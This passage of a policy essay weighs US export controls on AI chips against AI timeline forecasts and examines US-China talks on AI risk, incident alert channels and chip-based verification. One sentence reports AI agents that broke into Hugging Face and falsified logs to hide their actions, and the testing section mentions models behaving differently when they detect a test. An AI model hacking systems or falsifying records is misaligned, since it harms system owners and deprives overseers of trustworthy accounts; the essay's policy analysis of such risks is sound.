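Short timelines strengthen the case for controls that began years ago more than the case for new ones, which have much less time to work. China would have more AI chips today if it had been free to buy them since 2022, and no policy adopted now could make up that difference by next summer.

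The November 2026 rule on rented computing power, for example, does not fully apply until February 2027, and ChinaTalk's estimate of the delay it would cause is for the end of 2028. If decisive AI arrived in 2027, most of that delay would come too late.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They think China could probably steal the method for training it, and maybe the finished model. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, rather than a faster US race, because they believe companies are not on course to make such a system safe. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* similarly argues that on the shortest timelines the most important task is to cooperate to prevent loss of control, so fights over hardware probably do more harm than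 good.

That argument is strong against new restrictions that would anger Beijing and take a year to have much effect, but it is a weaker reason to lift existing ones. If the United States sold China large numbers of its best chips just when decisive AI was close, China could use them almost immediately, and nobody knows whether it would cooperate in return.

Controls on chipmaking machines take even longer to have an effect than controls on chips. A Chinese developer that cannot buy chips this year has less computing power next year, but a factory that cannot buy machines might not have produced chips for several years anyway. One participant in the forum discussion estimated that designing an AI chip takes 18 months to two years, and that building a plant takes two to three years in Taiwan or four in Arizona. If those estimates are right, policy today can still change which countries have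 computing power in five or six years. The essay's author replied that TSMC's first Arizona plant took five years from announcement to production, but later accepted that export controls probably do matter.

Because of these delays, Washington cannot wait until decisive AI is visibly close before it restricts machines. The winner-take-all case for such restrictions is strongest on a medium timeline, with decisive AI perhaps five to ten years away.

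### If decisive AI is decades away

Critics say that on long timelines the controls could leave the United States worse off even in the race they are meant to win. AI chips sold in 2026 will be obsolete by the 2040s, but if China builds its own chip industry because it cannot buy them, that industry would still exist. Phenomenal World (2025) judges the restrictions on AI chips at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as contained it. Brookings notes that the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5 model is about as good at coding as the latest American tools and relies entirely on Chinese chips.

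The latest rule seems to have strengthened this incentive. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says in a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit that China's priority is to end its dependence on the United States "within the next two to three years". The day after the rule came out, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell more than 6 per cent, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9 per cent. Investors evidently expected the rule to harm Chinese AI in the short term but eventually help the country's chip industry.

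The calculation can include this effect. Suppose there is an even chance that decisive AI arrives after the controls have stopped limiting China, and that the controls have by then reduced the American chance of leading by two percentage points. This adds 0.5 × 0.02 × 100, or 1, to the cost and raises the first threshold from 20 to 30 per cent. A reduction of eight points would raise it to 60 per cent.

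It is uncertain how much the controls drove China's effort to build a domestic chip industry, since Beijing had planned one before they began. Easing the controls now would not persuade Chinese leaders that American supplies were safe, so it might undo little of the harm already done. China also remains far from its goal. One forum participant cited an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. The essay's author replied that Chinese subsidies could change this over a decade or more, especially if the embargo continues.

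The self-reliance argument is stronger against limits on chip sales than against limits on sales of chipmaking machines. Selling chips takes customers away from Huawei, but the machines would help Huawei's suppliers make better chips for decades. A government with long timelines might sell China good chips and withhold the machines, much as Thompson proposes. This would still push China toward some self-reliance, because Chinese companies would have to develop their own machines.

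Long timelines also leave more years to negotiate limits on dangerous AI before either country is close to building it. The United States could offer to relax its export controls in exchange, but the offer loses value as Chinese chips improve and smugglers find new routes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it outdated to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint, partly because controls are hard to enforce when demand is rising quickly. If Washington wants to trade the controls for an agreement, it probably has to do so well before decisive AI is near.

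### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts of very capable AI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. The largest change since October 2026 came from METR's study of Anthropic, in which a team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. The scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of it.

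Lifland and his colleagues revised their forecasts five days later. They calculated that AI progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that by November. Their simpler methods now put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the new figure, puts it in early 2027.

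This update warrants caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI may learn faster than messier work. Lifland and his colleagues published quickly and acknowledge possible errors, though they doubt these would change their main conclusions.

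Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) compares several forecasts, including one from a panel of experts and successful amateur forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives figures from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of nearly 2,000 people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

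| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers so good that a company would rather keep them than the best human team | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus, via TechBullion | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | Early 2026 |
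| AI Impacts, via Portfolio | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, via Lee | AI that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050 | April–May 2026 |

The panel gave its date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. Lifland and his colleagues assume in their forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although Amodei and other company heads called for a deliberate slowdown in September.

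Forecast dates are hard to compare because they refer to such different events. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but gave the automation of every occupation a 50% chance only by 2098. Part of this 56-year gap may come from the wording of the questions. In October, the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, as Lee notes.

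None of these events is the same as decisive AI. An AI could do all office work without being able to find submarines or shoot down missiles. If a Chinese company built a similar system seven months later, the country that built the first one might never gain a decisive advantage. The definitions can also be too demanding. A system that could disable a rival's nuclear command network might be decisive even if it were useless at most office jobs or cost a hundred times as much as a human expert.

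To use these forecasts in the calculation, one has to multiply them by the chance that such AI would be decisive. Suppose that chance is one in three, which is again only an illustration:

- **Lifland and colleagues:** If AI better than top experts is certain to arrive within five years, *p* is about 33 per cent. That is above the 20 per cent threshold but well below 60.
- **Metaculus:** Its figures imply a chance of AGI of a little under 40 per cent by 2031, so *p* is about 13 per cent.
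- **The Forecasting Research Institute panel:** With a constant yearly chance, a median of 2050 implies about 14 per cent within five years, so *p* is about 5 per cent.

On these numbers, only the shortest forecasts justify the controls without a military benefit, and none does if the controls add 0.5 per cent a year to the risk of war. But if AGI were certain to be decisive, the Metaculus figures would also pass the 20 per cent threshold. So whether AI can defeat nuclear deterrents, which Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree about, matters as much here as when AGI arrives.

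Recent results give some reason to prefer the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The comparison covers only predictions about AI capabilities, so it does not show who is right about their military effects.

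The shorter forecasts also change quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. By November, Kokotajlo, who had previously seen an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, expected one in 2027. Washington can adjust its language within days and its chip sales within months, but restrictions on chipmaking machines take years to have their full effect, so they cannot follow every new forecast.

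## Whether racing makes cooperation on AI risk harder

The United States and China have discussed the dangers of AI even while competing over it. Officials have held at least two rounds of talks, and the countries' leaders have agreed to set up an alert channel and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. But neither government has accepted a limit on what its companies may build. Racing seems to restrict what the two governments can agree on more than whether they meet. China did suspend nuclear arms control talks in 2024, but it did so because of a dispute over Taiwan rather than over chips.

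### How racing could block agreement

A government that believes the winner takes everything has a strong reason to cheat on a safety agreement and to expect its rival to cheat too. In Katzke and Futerman's trust game, that expectation is enough to make a state race. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 shows how a promise without inspections can fail. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that it had prepared in secret.

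A race also makes each side suspicious of why the other wants to talk. The leader may think its rival wants to slow it down, while the rival may think the leader wants rules that preserve its lead. Trump agreed to an AI alert system in September 2026, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the United States ahead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for more cooperation on AI and objected to treating such subjects as security matters (VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026)). Beijing makes the same objection to chip controls, so it might see an American proposal to limit AI for safety as another attempt at containment.

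Secrecy makes cooperation harder because safety information often reveals capabilities. A report on how an AI agent broke into a computer network also shows how well the agent can hack. Nuclear safety has the same difficulty. In the 1990s China reportedly asked the United States for help with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. The Clinton administration refused because helping could have revealed too much about weapon design.

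Disputes over chips could also disrupt safety talks directly. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue of 2026 took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Bessent leads the American side in those trade talks and publicly defends the administration's chip restrictions. This arrangement gives AI safety the attention of very senior officials, but if the trade truce collapsed, the AI dialogue might collapse too.

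### Why dangerous rivals cooperate anyway

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated even as rivals because each could destroy the other by mistake. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about 12 hours to reach Washington in readable form. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the following year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Washington used the link to tell Moscow that the aircraft flying towards the ship were going to investigate, so that Moscow would not mistake the flight for an attack.

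AI could cause similar confusion if agents got into sensitive infrastructure. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government could then convince the other that it was not under attack. Both countries would also be in danger if terrorist groups used AI to make weapons. Bessent has suggested talks on uncontrollable agents and on keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities from such groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The United States gains nothing in the race if Chinese laboratories are bad at preventing these dangers.

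Some analysts think a secure American lead would make cooperation easier. Kyle Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence that America is ahead gives him more room to approve AI talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates the talks (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). If both are right, a wider American lead might make Washington more willing to approve talks and leave Beijing less convinced that it can catch up.

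Cold War history gives this idea mixed support:

- In 1946 the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international control system was working. The Soviet Union refused and built its own.
- China denounced the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and tested its first bomb the next year.
- The Soviet Union agreed to limit its long-range missiles in 1972, after it had largely caught up with the United States.
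- In 1983 American missiles began arriving in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks. They later came back, and a 1987 treaty eliminated this class of missile on both sides.

The 1987 treaty is the best example of bargaining from strength, but the United States had to give up the weapons that provided its leverage. Chip controls could work the same way only if Washington were willing to trade them away. The other three cases suggest that a country that is behind will resist limits that keep it behind. China makes this argument about nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) says negotiations with the United States and Russia would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller. If Chinese leaders see AI the same way, a larger American lead could make them more willing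 to discuss accidents but less willing to accept a cap.

### The record since 2023

The table lists the main steps towards and away from cooperation, with a dispute that was under way at the time.

| Date | Step | Dispute at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks | Tighter chip controls four weeks earlier | Talks in Geneva six months later |
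| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks | New US tariffs on the same day | No joint statement and no second round under Biden |
| 17 July 2024 | China suspends nuclear arms control talks | US arms sales to Taiwan | One round held, in November 2023 |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that people should control the use of nuclear weapons | Nuclear arms control talks still suspended | Both governments publish the pledge |
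| 20–25 September 2026 | AI talks in New York, then agreement on a dialogue and incident channel | Slow shipments of Chinese rare earths | Alert thresholds left undefined |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | New chip rule three days earlier | No written statement on military AI |

At the Geneva talks, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions. (Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation, later joined Anthropic.) Washington had said beforehand that its technology controls were not up for negotiation. The Chinese protest is fairly good evidence that the chip dispute spilled into a safety meeting, but it doesn't explain why no second meeting followed. The two sides may also have had little to discuss, because the Chinese delegation came mainly from the Foreign Ministry and American officials had hoped for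 more technical experts.

Biden and Xi still agreed to hold the Geneva talks a month after Washington tightened its chip controls. Disputes over Taiwan have been more disruptive. When China suspended the nuclear talks in 2024, its Foreign Ministry cited American arms sales to the island. In 2022, Beijing cancelled military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit there. If Trump approves the $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, Beijing might suspend the AI dialogue too.

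Four months after the 2024 suspension of talks, Xi agreed with Biden that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge required little change from either country, since the United States had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022, and nothing suggests that China planned to let a computer launch its missiles. But both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so each can hold the other to it. Leaders who want a successful summit can evidently agree on a brief statement even when their officials are not meeting.

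### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

The Beijing summit in May 2026 set up boards for trade and investment. AI became a formal subject in September. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led trade talks in New York that included AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

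Both governments published accounts of the agreement in nearly the same terms. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and that the next exchange will take place by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same purpose and month. The agreement was therefore firmer than one known only from an official's recollection of a conversation, though it obliged neither country to do more than talk.

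Trump did not agree to slow down or share technology. VOA reports that he does not want China to benefit from America's technological lead, and Axios notes that he has called beating China the main thing that matters in AI (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). McGuire thought the modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. An incident channel was possible because, unlike the slowdown Amodei called for in the same month, it doesn't require Trump to give up any part of the race.

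### The unwritten understanding on military AI

After the Shenzhen summit, Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. His own condition was that the regulations not "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). These remarks go further than his position in September, but almost any specific rule could still be disputed.

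The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent gave CNBC two versions of what the leaders had agreed about military AI. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. If an officer orders an attack and drones then choose their own targets, the attack satisfies the second version but perhaps not the first.

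VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is a general aim and does not mention military decisions. The leaders could have published more, since at the same gathering the United States, China and Russia issued a written declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks.

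Bessent's announcement is therefore weaker evidence of an agreement than the Biden–Xi pledge of 2024, although its subject is broader. An agreement of this kind would also be harder to check, because nobody outside an army can see whether a commander considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. Both armed forces have reasons to keep the limits vague. China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than an enemy, and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

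Bessent says this understanding has "nothing to do with competition". He is right about measures that don't affect either country's capabilities. But a rule requiring companies to test a model for six months before releasing it would affect competition, because the leading company would lose some of its advantage unless its rivals waited too.

### Whether the November dialogue met

No public account confirms that officials held the AI dialogue planned for November or that it produced anything. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing for it through the trade mechanism. Three days before that date, Abiri's commentary on the Chinese site Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still treated the dialogue as upcoming.

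The Korea Times had suggested that the promised "next exchange" might mean the leaders' meeting. If so, the exchange took place on 19 November and produced the undefined guardrails and Bessent's understanding. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the two sides would exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, but there is no sign that they have done so yet.

The leaders discussed AI risk in the same week that Washington introduced its chip rule, so new controls don't always stop such discussions. The rule may still have done harm, because nobody knows what Beijing might have put in writing without it. Beijing had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly, including a trade truce due to expire in January. The same rule might have ended the dialogue in a year when China had less to lose. A missed meeting on 27 November wouldn't prove that the rule was to blame either,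 since governments often postpone talks for ordinary reasons.

### What an incident channel would need

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) warns that joint safety work could advance harmful capabilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or let a participant sabotage the other's systems. It concludes that shared safety procedures and methods of verifying claims about AI are among the more suitable subjects for cooperation. Judged by the same risks, incident alerts are fairly safe to share if they describe the harm and not the model.

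The September agreement doesn't specify which incidents would require an alert. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests alerts for unauthorised access by an AI agent to websites in either country. Several incidents in 2026 would have met that much lower threshold. An investor quoted by AFP asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

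Triolo points out that each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can't warn a rival about something it hasn't heard of. Each would also need technical staff who could judge a report quickly. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that news of an incident involving nuclear command systems go straight to the two leaders.

An alert also has to be believable. Suppose American AI agents disable a Chinese power station, and Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. Washington then sends a message calling it an accident, as it always would after a real accident. The more likely Beijing thinks Washington would be to send the same message after a deliberate attack, the less the message will reassure Beijing.

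| Share of deliberate attacks that Washington would call accidents | Chance that the attack was deliberate, after the message |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 30% |

These numbers are illustrative, but racing could weaken the channel in this way even if both governments kept it open. A government that expects its rival to lie learns nothing from the rival's message. Washington could make the message more convincing by sending it before China noticed the damage, or by attaching records of what the agents did. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. An honest government might therefore unknowingly pass on false evidence.

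The channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful at times of tension if the two sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. A minister's refusal to take a call sends a political message, so it might also help to put technical staff in charge of routine alerts, which they could answer without sending one.

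### Testing and verification

Sharing methods for testing AI is useful but riskier than sharing alerts. American and Chinese specialists could agree on how many times to repeat a test, how to report the results, and how to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. This would do little to help a laboratory build a stronger model. But a set of test questions about biological weapons could teach a reader which steps are difficult, and methods for getting the best performance out of a model during a test can also improve it in ordinary use. The two governments would do better to share the general procedure and each run the sensitive tests themselves.

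The United States and China have little experience of working together on AI risk. An international network of government AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States but not China. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Voice of America that the most realistic first step is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

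If the two governments ever agreed to limit AI development, verification would matter most. Arms control treaties have tended to cover what each side could check. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections to tell them apart from earthquakes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. In AI, as in biology, the same work can have peaceful or military uses. But training the most advanced models takes large data centres, which are much easier to find than a laboratory.

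Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check what those data centres do without publishing their secrets:

1. Each AI chip occasionally saves a short code calculated from the model it is training. The code identifies the model but does not reveal it.
2. Inspectors collect the codes from a random sample of chips.
3. The developer supplies training records that account for those codes.
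4. Inspectors rerun small parts of the training in a secure place to make sure the records are genuine.

Inspectors may need to check only a modest sample of chips to detect a forbidden training run. If 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre took part in one, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Given Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, an agreement would be worthwhile even with much weaker inspections. The method is still a proposal, though, and a government would have to trust that its rival had not tampered with the chips or the secure site.

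Export controls on chips make it harder, in one respect, to verify an AI agreement by inspecting chips. Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, and smugglers have taken many into China. A Chinese company that owned smuggled chips would have good reason to hide them. An agreement might therefore have to promise not to punish companies for declaring such chips, and it would be difficult to win support for that promise in Washington.

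### What China and the scientists propose

China has published several plans for governing AI internationally. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for risk-based testing and for AI to stay under human control. It also opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt AI supply chains, so China has put its complaint about chip controls into its main safety proposal. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. These plans give poorer countries a large role and mostly leave open how inspections would work.

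The United States and China each supported the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024. The resolutions were not binding, so neither country gave up much. The two governments now disagree on where to negotiate. Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel but is willing to talk to Washington as well, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump rejects global regulation, so direct talks are the only channel both governments currently accept for new agreements.

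Scientists have agreed on more. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross: seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, deceiving its developers, and copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, participants called for national authorities to respond to AI incidents and for an international body to coordinate their work.

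The incident channel resembles part of the Venice proposal, but there is no direct evidence that the scientists influenced it. Scientists can also agree more easily than governments because they don't have to enforce the limits or answer for losing a lead. Cold War scientists had the same freedom at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. Their discussions of how to detect nuclear tests contributed to the 1963 test ban treaty, but the American and Soviet governments signed it only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them.
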